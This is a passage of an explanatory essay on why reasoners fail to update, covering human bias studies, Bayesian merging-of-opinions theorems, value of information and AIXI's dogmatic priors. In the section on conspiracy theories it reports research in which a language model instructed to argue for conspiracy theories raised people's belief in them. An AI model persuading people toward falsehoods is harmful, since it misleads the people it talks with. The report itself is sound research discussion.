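A second body of research, however, suggests that intelligence offers little protection from "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate and produce arguments in favour of one's own side. When researchers asked students to argue for and against a proposal, the more intelligent students produced more arguments, but the extra ones were mostly for their own side. In a survey of students' opinions on fifteen issues, smokers played down the dangers of second-hand smoke, and heavy drinkers played down the dangers of alcohol. The bias was no smaller among the more able half of the students on any of the fifteen issues.

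In one experiment, researchers told some students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Each student saw only one version, so none of them could notice the inconsistency. The more intelligent students were just as biased as the rest.

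Ability does help when the task tells people to set their opinions aside. For example, it is valid to infer that cigarettes are healthy from the premises that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes. Intelligent people are better at seeing this if the instructions tell them to assume the premises. They seem more able to reason impartially, but no more likely than others to do so unprompted. This may be the most useful finding for thinking about other minds, because it distinguishes being able to correct a bias from noticing it. However, the students came from universities, where the range of ability is narrow, which makes any effect of ability harder to detect.

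Together, the experiments suggest that ability helps most with questions that have a checkable answer and does little to remove people's bias towards their own side. The evidence that it generally makes this bias worse is weak.

### Phobias, prophecies and conspiracy theories

These experiments are all brief, and a person might shift a belief slightly in response to one report but still hold it for life. Alexander's most vivid examples are of people who encounter overwhelming evidence and still don't change their minds.

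Flooding is a treatment in which patients face the thing they fear at full strength. Clinical trials contradict Alexander's claim that it "didn't really work" and left patients more afraid. In 1971 Isaac Marks, John Boulougouris and Pedro Marset gave 16 phobic patients both flooding and desensitization, a gentler, gradual treatment, and flooding reduced their fears more. The psychologist Lars-Göran Öst later developed a treatment for specific phobias that takes a single session of up to three hours. In his 1989 report on 20 patients, 90% were much improved or fully recovered about four years later. In a British trial with 268 children, published in 2022, one session worked about as well as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy.

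Unlike someone locked in a room with a Rottweiler, a patient in Öst's method agrees to each step, and the therapist demonstrates it first and works up from easier steps to harder ones. Alexander may therefore be right that how the evidence is presented matters. But a decades-old fear can fade in an afternoon, so it seems unlikely that good experiences with dogs usually deepen such fears. Many dog phobias probably last because people who have them avoid dogs and so have few good experiences to learn from.

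His other example is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted a great flood for December 1954. The book became the standard evidence that believers grow more fervent when a prophecy fails. Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), checked it against newly opened archives and found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and fell apart soon after it. Martin recanted. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. Riecken, for instance, posed as a spiritual authority within the group. The most famous case therefore no longer supports the idea that failed prophecies make believers more fervent, though one group's collapse can't prove that this never happens in any cult.

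Conspiracy theories seem a harder test, since believers can treat missing evidence as part of the cover-up. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they stopped the AI from using facts and evidence, so politeness and attention alone don't explain it.

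Many of these people had probably never heard a good answer to their reasons. General debunking often misses the detail that a believer finds convincing, and few friends know enough about a topic like the melting point of steel to discuss it. Even so, a 20% drop left most participants still believing, and persuasion can also strengthen belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that an AI told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief about as much as one told to argue against it lowered belief. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at spreading the theories. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage when the persuader is honest.

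### What people can reveal about other minds

Human experiments compare people who differ slightly in ability and are otherwise built alike. The most and least numerate participants have the same kind of memory, care about what their friends think and get tired of arithmetic. If one of these shared features causes the bias, comparing people will show that ability doesn't remove it, but a mind without that feature might never have the bias. Another kind of mind could also have faults that no person has and no psychologist has tested for.

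Stagnaro and colleagues' survey also took only about eleven minutes, and no respondent's plans depended on reading the table correctly. An agent that would lose something by being wrong about gun control would have more reason to check the calculation, but it would have no such reason for a truth that never affected its goals.

People also have limited control over how they learn. A machine could recalculate its opinion of dogs after finding a mistake if it had stored every encounter with a dog in full. But if it stored only the label "dangerous", it would be no more able to revise that opinion than the woman who counted verdicts, however well it planned.

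## When reasoners with different priors come to agree

A reasoner could have none of the human weaknesses that psychologists study. It could store everything it observes, count each piece of evidence once and apply the odds rule without error, and still start from a prior unlike anyone else's. It isn't obvious that evidence would ever bring it to agree with other reasoners, or to believe the truth.

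Mathematicians call the process by which reasoners with different priors come to agree "merging of opinions". Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea back at least to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who gave a version for a limited class of priors in 1937. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the first general theorem in 1962. Vovk adds that it became popular with Bayesian statisticians because it gives some objectivity to probabilities that start out as personal opinion.

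### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Two people watch the same coin. Before the first toss, one reasons as if she had already seen one head and one tail, and the other as if he had seen two heads and eighteen tails. The coin then lands heads 60% of the time.

| Tosses seen | Heads | Her probability that the next toss is heads | His probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 58.3% | 26.7% |
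| 100 | 60 | 59.8% | 51.7% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60.0% | 59.9% |

They start 40 percentage points apart and end a tenth of a point apart, although neither has listened to the other.

Blackwell and Dubins showed that this happens far more widely. Let P and Q be two reasoners' priors over all the infinite sequences of observations they might see, and let x₁, …, xₜ be the first t observations. Take any event A that the sequence will settle, such as "the next toss lands heads" or "heads make up more than half of all tosses in the long run". After t observations the two reasoners may give A different probabilities. The largest such gap, over all events, is

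d(t) = sup |P(A given x₁, …, xₜ) − Q(A given x₁, …, xₜ)|

where "sup" means, in effect, the maximum over every A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the standard name for this gap, the total variation distance. The theorem is then:

If Q(A) = 0 implies P(A) = 0 for every event A, then d(t) → 0 with P-probability 1.

Suppose the second reasoner gives zero probability only to events that the first also gives zero probability. Then the first can be certain that, as both see more of the same evidence, their predictions about the entire future will become arbitrarily close.

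This condition is called absolute continuity, and it can hold in one direction without holding in the other. If it holds in both, the two reasoners give probability zero to exactly the same events, and both are certain that they will merge. *Essays on Learning and Induction* says that the differences in their priors "wash out".

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, point out that the theorem is about agreement if P is a second person's opinion, and about accuracy if P is the process that actually produces the observations. In the second case, a reasoner who hasn't ruled out what is really going on will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knows the true probabilities. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes in either case, so it could take longer than any real reasoner has.

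To see why the theorem holds, we can multiply together the probabilities Q gave to each observation in turn, then divide by the same product for P. If the observations follow P and Q keeps making noticeably different forecasts, this ratio shrinks towards zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states that absolute continuity holds exactly when, with P-probability 1, the ratio does not shrink to zero. So under absolute continuity, Q's forecasts can't keep differing noticeably from P's.

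The easiest way to meet the condition is to give the truth some prior probability, however small. Suppose the observations follow a fixed pattern with no randomness, and the reasoner initially gives that pattern a probability of one in a billion. It guesses the next observation wrongly only if it gave the actual one a probability of at most a half. Each wrong guess therefore at least doubles the probability it gives the true pattern. As Leike shows, this puts a fixed limit on the number of mistakes the reasoner will ever make. Here the limit is 29, because one in a billion doubled 30 times would exceed 1.

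Two reasoners can disagree forever even if neither ever sees something it thought impossible. In another of Leike's examples, one reasoner is certain that a coin has a two-thirds chance of heads on each toss, and the other is certain that the chance is one third. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, so no run will ever refute either outright. But the first is certain that heads will make up two thirds of the tosses in the long run, and the second gives this a probability of zero. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 33 percentage points apart forever. Pomatto and colleagues show that, apart from technicalities, absolute continuity is necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

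Reasoners can also merge in a weaker sense, in which only their forecasts of the near future come to agree. The woman in the table spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias, so she gives zero probability to the bias being exactly 60% and will never come to believe that the long-run share of heads is exactly 60%. Her forecast for the next toss, or the next ten, still gets arbitrarily close to correct as she sees more tosses. An agent would rarely need more than such short-range forecasts to make plans.

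Persistent disagreement about predictions also costs somebody money. Vovk imagines two forecasters who announce probabilities for each new observation, and two gamblers, each of whom bets against one forecaster at that forecaster's odds. Suppose the second forecaster never calls something impossible that the first thinks possible. Then the gamblers have a joint strategy that makes at least one of them infinitely rich, unless the gaps between the forecasts shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. This is a precise version of the argument that a capable mind would notice its errors because they get in the way of its goals, but it applies only to errors about things on which someone could settle a bet.

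### Reasoners who are certain they will succeed

Blackwell and Dubins compared one prior with another. A companion theorem, which philosophers credit to Joseph Doob or to Paul Lévy, compares a single reasoner with the truth. Let H be any claim that the whole infinite sequence of observations would settle. Then, with P-probability 1,

P(H given x₁, …, xₜ) → 1 if H is true, and → 0 if H is false.

By its own estimate, then, a reasoner's chance of ending up certain of H is exactly its present credence in H.

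"P-probability" means the probability that the reasoner itself assigns, so a reasoner's confidence that it will find the truth is no evidence that it will. Someone who is certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads satisfies the theorem. He is sure that he will end up with the truth about the long-run share of heads, because he is sure that he already has it. If the real chance is two thirds, he will be wrong forever.

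Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), thinks this is a serious defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. He imagines someone who sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. No finite number of digits can settle the question. Belot calls a reasoner open-minded about it if, whatever digits have come so far, some further digits would bring its credence that the sequence is periodic to a half or more, and others would bring it below a half.

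An opponent can make such a reasoner change its mind forever. The opponent shows a repeating pattern until the reasoner thinks the sequence is probably periodic, breaks the pattern until the reasoner thinks it probably isn't, then starts repeating a longer pattern, and so on. Sequences like this aren't rare in Belot's sense, since if two players take turns adding blocks of digits, one of them can force such a sequence whatever the other does. Yet the reasoner must assign probability zero to ever meeting one. Closed-minded reasoners have a similar problem, because Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences and assigns them a total probability of zero.

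Bayesians have answered him in different ways. The philosopher Adam Elga would give up countable additivity, the rule that when infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be put in a list, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, someone could suppose that a lottery is equally likely to pick any whole number. Each number would have probability zero, although one of them is certain to win. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), Elga finds credences that break this rule and for which Doob's conclusion is false. A reasoner who held them could admit that it might never find the truth.

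This modesty has drawbacks. *Deceptive Credences* shows that credences without countable additivity can approach certainty in a falsehood, and the reasoner cannot tell this from approaching certainty in a truth. Pomatto and colleagues show that two reasoners with such credences can give the same probability to every finite run of data and still disagree about the infinite sequence, so no data will ever favour one view over the other. They also show that if self-proclaimed experts may announce any credences of this kind, an ignorant expert can, with high probability, pass any test that an honest expert would expect to pass. But some tests can expose ignorant experts if all experts must announce credences that merge with every compatible set of credences.

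It is still unclear how much learning is possible without the rule. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) show in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* that a theorem published in 2021 is false. The theorem was supposed to identify exactly when one strong form of convergence still holds.

Simon Huttegger's reply, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), seems more useful for thinking about real reasoners. Huttegger argues that most of Belot's worries go away if convergence means learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Only infinitely many observations could reveal whether an endless sequence is periodic, and no plan with a finite horizon depends on the answer.

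*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* instead attacks Belot's standard of typicality, arguing that it demands extreme opinions about how frequencies behave in the long run. The complaint has some force. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so form a negligible set by Belot's topological standard, as Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability*. Zaffora Blando also shows that for several natural classes of simpler question, success is typical by both the probabilistic and the topological standard. Every sufficiently complex class, however, contains questions on which it isn't.

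Zaffora Blando accepts the limited point that survives all these replies. The convergence theorem shows that anyone with coherent credences is committed to thinking that they can learn from experience, but it doesn't show, from a standpoint outside those credences, that a Bayesian's methods are reliable.

### Zero priors and missing hypotheses

A prior of exactly zero never changes under the odds rule, but a tiny nonzero prior can rise quickly. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of one in a billion and then makes independent observations, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Thirty observations multiply the odds by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which makes them slightly better than even.

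A reasoner who gives the truth zero probability isn't always trapped. The woman with the coin gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 60%, but she predicted very well because she gave positive probability to every range of biases around it. Belot cites a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 about repeated chance processes with finitely many possible outcomes. It says that a reasoner's probabilities will converge on the true chances if and only if her prior gives positive probability to every range of values around them. Someone who gives zero probability to all biases above 50% will never estimate the bias at more than 50%, even if it is 60%.

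With infinitely many possible outcomes, even this much open-mindedness can fail to lead a reasoner to the truth. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet makes a reasoner ever more certain of the second when the first is true. The example is contrived, and other priors for the same problem do lead to the truth. But it means that a reasoner could rule nothing out, in the everyday sense, and still become confident of something false.

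No prior lets a reasoner learn to predict every sequence. Leike describes a sequence, due to the computer scientist Shane Legg, that is constructed from a reasoner's own forecasts. The next digit is 1 if the reasoner gives 0 a probability of at least a half, and 0 otherwise. However long the reasoner watches, it never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance, although someone who knew the rule would never make a mistake. A superhuman reasoner has a sequence like this too, but would encounter it in practice only if something in the world could work out the reasoner's forecasts and had some reason to defy them.

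A more ordinary problem is that the truth is not among the hypotheses that the reasoner considers. The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens then. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a reasoner considers only two possibilities, 50% and 90%. A head is evidence for 90%, and multiplies the odds on the 50% hypothesis by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A tail is evidence against it, and multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Ten typical tosses contain six heads and four tails, so together they multiply the odds by

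(5/9)⁶ × 5⁴ ≈ 18.4

After a hundred tosses with sixty heads, the odds on 50% have grown by a factor of about four trillion. The reasoner becomes practically certain of something false, even though it makes each update correctly.

In general, credence piles up on the hypothesis whose forecasts are closest to the truth, where the distance between a true chance p and a hypothesis q is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

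For p = 0.6, using natural logarithms, D is about 0.02 when q = 0.5 and about 0.31 when q = 0.9, so the first reasoner would settle on 50%. A second reasoner who also considered 60%, where D is zero, would settle on that instead. The two would still disagree however many tosses of the same coin they watched.

The first reasoner has strong evidence that something is wrong, because a fair coin would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads 600 or more times in 1,000 tosses. But Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so a hypothesis that fits the data terribly can still come out ahead of one that fits worse. Statisticians guard against this by checking whether their best model could plausibly have produced the data, which the odds rule doesn't do.

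Whether the mistake does damage depends on what the reasoner uses its forecasts for. In Leike's example, a coin lands heads a third of the time, and a predictor puts the chance at a quarter. The two probabilities never merge, but someone who only has to name the likelier side will say "tails" every time under either, and will be right equally often. Bets at varying odds would reveal the error, but a reasoner whose goals only ever required naming the likelier side would have no reason to notice it.

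### Minds that expect patterns to reverse

The most extreme examples of unusual priors come from Yudkowsky, who imagined minds that expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far. The more often the sun has risen, the less they expect it to rise tomorrow. If someone points out that this way of thinking has always failed them, they take that as a reason to expect it to work next time.

A mind like this can obey every law of probability. The woman in the coin example follows a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After h heads in n tosses, her probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). An anti-inductive mind could count tails instead of heads, making its probability for heads (n − h + 1)/(n + 2). After ten heads in a row, she gives 92% to another head and it gives 8%, and after a hundred the figures are 99% and 1%. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, its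 probability for heads will settle at 40%.

The two priors can't merge, because each assigns probability zero to something to which the other assigns probability one. The anti-inductive mind is certain that heads and tails will balance in the long run, since it expects any excess of one to make the other more likely. She gives an exact long-run balance probability zero.

But the trap needs complete certainty. Suppose the mind had kept a one-in-a-billion credence that Laplace's rule was right. The chance of n heads in a row is 1/(n + 1) under Laplace's rule and 1/(n + 1)! under the reversed rule, where (n + 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers up to n + 1. So n heads favour Laplace's rule by a factor of n!, which passes a billion at n = 13, and thirteen heads in a row would be enough to change the mind's view.

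This suggests that anti-inductive priors pose little threat to a reasoner that is already superhuman at getting what it wants. A mind that applied the reversed rule to everything would expect bread to poison it because bread had always fed it, and would never become good at anything. The more serious possibility is a prior that is odd about only one subject, in a reasoner that has had few observations about that subject, or none that affected its plans.

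### When reasoners disagree about what the evidence means

In the failures described so far, someone has a defective prior or a poor list of hypotheses, which causes errors in their predictions. Reasoners can also disagree permanently even when nobody has ruled anything out and everybody predicts perfectly.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave an early example in his textbook on probability. Two people who are equally confident that a drug is safe hear a man on television call it unsafe. One trusts him and becomes alarmed, while the other thinks he is a liar and is not alarmed. Both heard the same words and reasoned correctly, but their opinions of the drug are now far apart.

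In a cleaner case, a source either always tells the truth or always states the opposite. Anna and Ben both give some claim H a probability of 0.5. Anna thinks the source is truthful with probability 0.9, Ben with probability 0.2, and both consider its truthfulness independent of whether H is true. The source then reports that H is true. Each of them has four cases to consider.

| Case | Report | Anna before | Ben before | Anna after | Ben after |
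|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source truthful | "H" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| H true, source contrary | "not H" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| H false, source truthful | "not H" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| H false, source contrary | "H" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The report rules out the two middle cases. For both Anna and Ben, the probabilities of the first and last cases add up to 0.5, so each person doubles them to make them sum to 1. Anna's credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

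Neither has learned anything about the source. A truthful source had a 50% chance of reporting H, because H had a 50% chance of being true, and a contrary source had the same chance, because H was equally likely to be false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so Anna still trusts the source at 0.9 and Ben at 0.2. Neither could have predicted which way the report would move them.

Now Anna and Ben ask the source about H again. It will repeat its answer in both of the remaining cases, so they are both certain what it will say. Hearing the answer again therefore leaves Anna at 0.9 and Ben at 0.2, however many times they ask.

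This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. Their theorem implies that Anna and Ben will come to make the same predictions about the reports, which are all they observe, and they have done so from the start. They disagree about H, which they never observe.

Asking the source about other things may not help. Suppose they ask it about a hundred unrelated claims, and both think each claim is as likely to be true as false. Anna and Ben then give any particular sequence of a hundred answers the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so their trust in the source doesn't change. Afterward, Anna is 90% confident that all hundred answers are right, and Ben is 80% confident that all hundred are wrong.

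The two reasoners stay deadlocked only while they can't check any of the source's claims for themselves. If the source says that it is raining and they look outside and see rain, both know that the source is truthful, and from then on they agree about everything it has told them.

Agreement can also depend on Anna and Ben sharing an estimate of how often the claims are true. Suppose both think that 70% of such claims are true. They would then expect a truthful source to say "true" about 70% of the time and a contrary one about 30%. If seven out of ten answers are "true", the odds that the source is truthful rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Ben's trust goes from 20% to 88% and Anna's from 90% to 99.6%, so they nearly agree after ten questions. If Ben had instead thought that only 30% of such claims are true, he would have expected a contrary source to say "true" 70% of the time, and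 the same answers would have made him surer that the source was contrary.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that the problem doesn't depend on having such a peculiar source. In their model, people see endless noisy signals about a claim and are not quite sure how the signals relate to it. For instance, suppose the results of some test turn out positive 70% of the time in the long run. Two people who watch long enough will both come to know this figure exactly. What it shows about H is another matter:

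final odds on H = prior odds × (how probable a figure of 70% was if H is true) / (how probable it was if H is false)

The results don't determine the last ratio. One person may have thought a figure of 70% nine times as probable if H is true as if it is false, and another only a quarter as probable. If both start at even odds, then after infinitely many results they will give H probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the same numbers as Anna and Ben. The infinite stream of data amounts to a single piece of evidence, and they disagree about whether it supports H or counts against it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how the signals work can leave people's beliefs substantially different in the limit.

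All these examples have the same structure, which statisticians call nonidentifiability. If every possible set of observations is as probable when a claim is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the final odds equal the prior odds. Belot's example is a coin with a two-thirds bias towards either heads or tails, which may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Someone who hears only the results of the tosses will learn which way the bias goes. But if they began 80% sure that the coin was a quarter, and think the denomination is unrelated to the bias, they will still be 80% sure after a million tosses. Belot notes that this is an unusual case in which Bayesians can admit in advance that they may never learn the truth.

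Reasoners can therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree permanently about a claim, if the predictions are the same whether or not it is true. Strictly speaking, none of them has a trapped prior, because they never get evidence against their beliefs. Those who are wrong are unresponsive to the truth only in the sense that they never come to believe it, and updating better wouldn't help them.

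An agent could also be wrong about such a claim without being less competent. If it wants to win bets on the tosses, it loses nothing by being wrong about the coin's denomination. But a claim can matter to an agent's goals without affecting its observations. Suppose H is that a distant village has enough food, and that Anna and Ben both want to help hungry people. Anna will send her money elsewhere and Ben will send his to the village. If news of the village only ever comes through the source, whichever of them is wrong will never find out. If moral claims also make no difference to what anyone observes, two superhuman reasoners might agree on every forecast and still disagree about what is right.

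In practice, Anna or Ben could visit the village, and someone who wanted to know the coin's denomination could pick it up and look. The theorems leave out such choices, because in them the observations arrive whatever the reasoner does. An agent that has to act to get its evidence may judge that looking isn't worth it.

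## Agents that never test a belief, or never act on what they learn

Whether the man who is sure the footbridge will collapse should test his belief depends on what it would cost him to find out.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. Suppose the road takes the man an hour longer than the bridge, and he considers a fall as bad as losing 1,000 hours. He gives the bridge a 1% chance of being sound. He would lose 990 hours on average by crossing, so he takes the road and loses one. An engineer who is never wrong then offers to tell him, for free, whether the bridge is sound. There is a 1% chance that she will say yes, in which case he will cross and lose nothing. Otherwise he will take the road. His expected loss falls from 1 hour to 0.99, so her answer is worth only 36 seconds to him, but he has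 no reason to refuse it.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. Suppose an inquiry has possible results e₁, …, eₙ. The expected utility of any act A before the inquiry is the average of its expected utilities after each result:

EU(A) = P(e₁) × EU(A given e₁) + … + P(eₙ) × EU(A given eₙ)

Let A be the act the agent would choose without looking. If it looks first, it can still choose A, or switch when a result favours a better act. Each switch raises expected utility given that result, and the expected utility of looking is the average over all possible results. So free evidence never lowers expected utility, and it raises it if there is any chance of a result that would change the agent's choice for the better. Leonard Savage also proved a version, and Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for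 Probability Kinematics* (1989) extends it to agents who remain unsure of what they observed.

An ideal agent that was 99% sure of a falsehood would expect free evidence to confirm it, but would still look at the evidence. This is some reassurance about trapped priors.

Philosophers disagree about how far the theorem reaches. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls it Bayesian lore that every supposed exception involves some hidden downside to learning. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They think you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. But everyone agrees that an agent can reasonably decline evidence when the downsides of getting it outweigh the benefits, and this will always be true of some evidence.

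### When the only test is dangerous

Suppose there is no engineer, and the man can test the bridge only by walking on it. A simpler problem of the same kind has an agent that chooses between two options in every round. The safe option pays 0.5 each time. The other actually pays 0.9, but the agent is 99% sure that trying it even once will end all reward for ever. By the agent's estimate, the average reward per round from trying it is

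0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

The agent expects the other option to pay far less than the safe option's 0.5 per round, so it never tries that option. Taking the safe option gives the agent no evidence about the other one, so it stays 99% sure of its mistaken belief. Over 1,000 rounds it collects 500 when it could have had 900.

The agent has updated and planned correctly. Any reasoner with the same beliefs and the same two options would make the same choice, however intelligent it was. It would try the option only if it put the chance of disaster below about 44%. Greater intelligence could help it find a safer test, such as pushing a loaded cart across the bridge, if one exists.

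The agent stays stuck because it thinks the disaster would be permanent. Suppose instead that it is 99% sure the second option yields nothing, and knows it can go back to the safe option afterwards. Trying the second option once would lose it 0.491 on average in that round, but it would have a 1% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 in every later round, an average gain of 0.004 a round. If at least 123 more rounds remain, the total average gain exceeds the loss, so a patient agent would find out the truth. Patience makes no difference when the disaster is permanent, because a longer future raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

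The second problem is an example of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and can always switch. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that as an optimal Bayesian agent becomes more patient, its average payoff in such a problem approaches what it would earn if it knew the truth, provided that each option has a finite, known set of possible payoffs.

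An impatient agent can miss the truth even with an unremarkable prior. Suppose it values each round's reward 10% less than the previous round's, and the safe option always gives a reward of 0.45. The other option gives a reward of 1 on 90% of tries and nothing otherwise. The agent starts with no opinion about this rate and estimates it by Laplace's rule. If the first two tries both fail, which has a 1% chance of happening, the agent will estimate the rate at 25%, and its best plan is to return to the safe option for good. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that optimal agents can settle on the worse option in this way. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) attributes this to the agent discounting future rewards, and adds that an optimal agent can learn completely without discounting.

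### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

A prior can keep an agent from testing anything. This has been proved for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a model of ideal general intelligence. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts by giving simpler environments exponentially more probability, updates on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none does better on average when environments are weighted by AIXI's prior.

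An environment is simple in this sense if a short program can generate it, and the program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

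Their construction starts with any policy that a computer could follow. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history, and it can be as foolish as "do nothing". Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter add a special environment ν, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, ν sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. The new prior is

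ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. The theory allows weights that add up to less than 1, so only their proportions matter. Hell's share is ½ divided by (½ + ε/2), which equals 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε is 0.01. The ordinary mixture has the remaining share, ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so hell's share stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent lives. Now suppose the agent considers a different action. If ν is right, the action will bring no reward ever again. If ξ is right, it will bring an average reward of at most 1. So its expected value is at most

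1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Following the policy is worth whatever ξ predicts for it, because ν agrees with ξ there. As long as that is more than ε, the agent will keep to the policy. It can break out only if its prospects under the policy fall to ε or below, since it then has almost nothing to lose. With ε at 0.01, a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward is enough to hold the agent for ever.

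Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the expectation of hell would make the agent follow any dogma. It resembles the coin whose denomination no toss could reveal, except that here the agent could settle the question with a single action, but its belief stops it from taking that action.

The agent still predicts the results of its own policy accurately. Hutter had proved that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value, much as two reasoners' opinions merge when they see the same evidence. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its policy gets only every third digit right, while a random guesser would get half right. The agent can learn that its next answer will earn nothing and still give that answer, because it expects to lose all future reward if it gives any other. If it cared only about the next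 reward, that expected loss wouldn't deter it, and it would predict well. Looking further ahead makes the agent do worse here, whereas it helped in a bandit problem.

A mind like this would not outperform anyone at predicting digits. But the policy could instead be that of a superb planner that runs a company, wins at chess and never opens one particular door. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior would be superhuman by any ordinary test, but it would never learn what was behind the door. This is the theoretical result that comes closest to showing that a superhuman instrumental reasoner could leave a truth untested forever.

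*AIXIjs* (2017) simulates a limited version of the agent on a small grid. The agent starts in a corner with a prior that the neighbouring squares are very probably traps. It expects to lose 5 points at every step for ever if it enters a trap, but only 1 if it waits. The grid has no traps, and another square often gives 100 points, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole run. This shows that the mechanism works in a running program. It doesn't show how often such priors arise, because the experimenters chose this one to produce the effect.

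### How contrived the prior is

Leike and Hutter themselves call the programming language behind the dogmatic prior unnatural. In an ordinary language, the program for hell has to include a description of the policy and an instruction to stop all reward after any departure from it. The program would be longer than one for the same world without the threat, so AIXI would give it less weight.

Finding a principle that rules such languages out is harder. Requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen language and some standard one would still allow some dogmatic languages. With ε at 0.01, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but that description is short if the policy is "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose the standard language. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt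 by Markus Müller to identify which languages are natural by how easily other languages can simulate them. It failed because the calculation had no stable solution.

Real agents may get stuck with less elaborate priors than the theorem's. One mistaken belief was enough to trap the agent with two options, and its problem did not involve programming languages. But hell in the theorem gives no warning before the agent arrives there, while most real dangers give some. A weak bridge creaks, for example, and an agent can watch whether other people cross it safely. Collecting such evidence takes almost no effort or risk, so by Good's theorem a capable agent would do it. It is most likely to leave a truth untested when only a drastic and irreversible act would reveal it.

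### Exploring anyway

Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior cannot trap an agent in an environment where it can always get from any state to any other, provided that the agent plans further and further ahead as time goes on. The agent can then recover from any mistake, and the best Bayesian policy eventually does as well as if the agent had known the truth from the start.

Where mistakes can be permanent, one remedy is to make the agent explore even when it calculates that it would do better not to. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that does this in bursts, whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which gradually falls. In the long run, its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whatever programming language defined its prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions it knows are very likely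 to turn out extremely badly.

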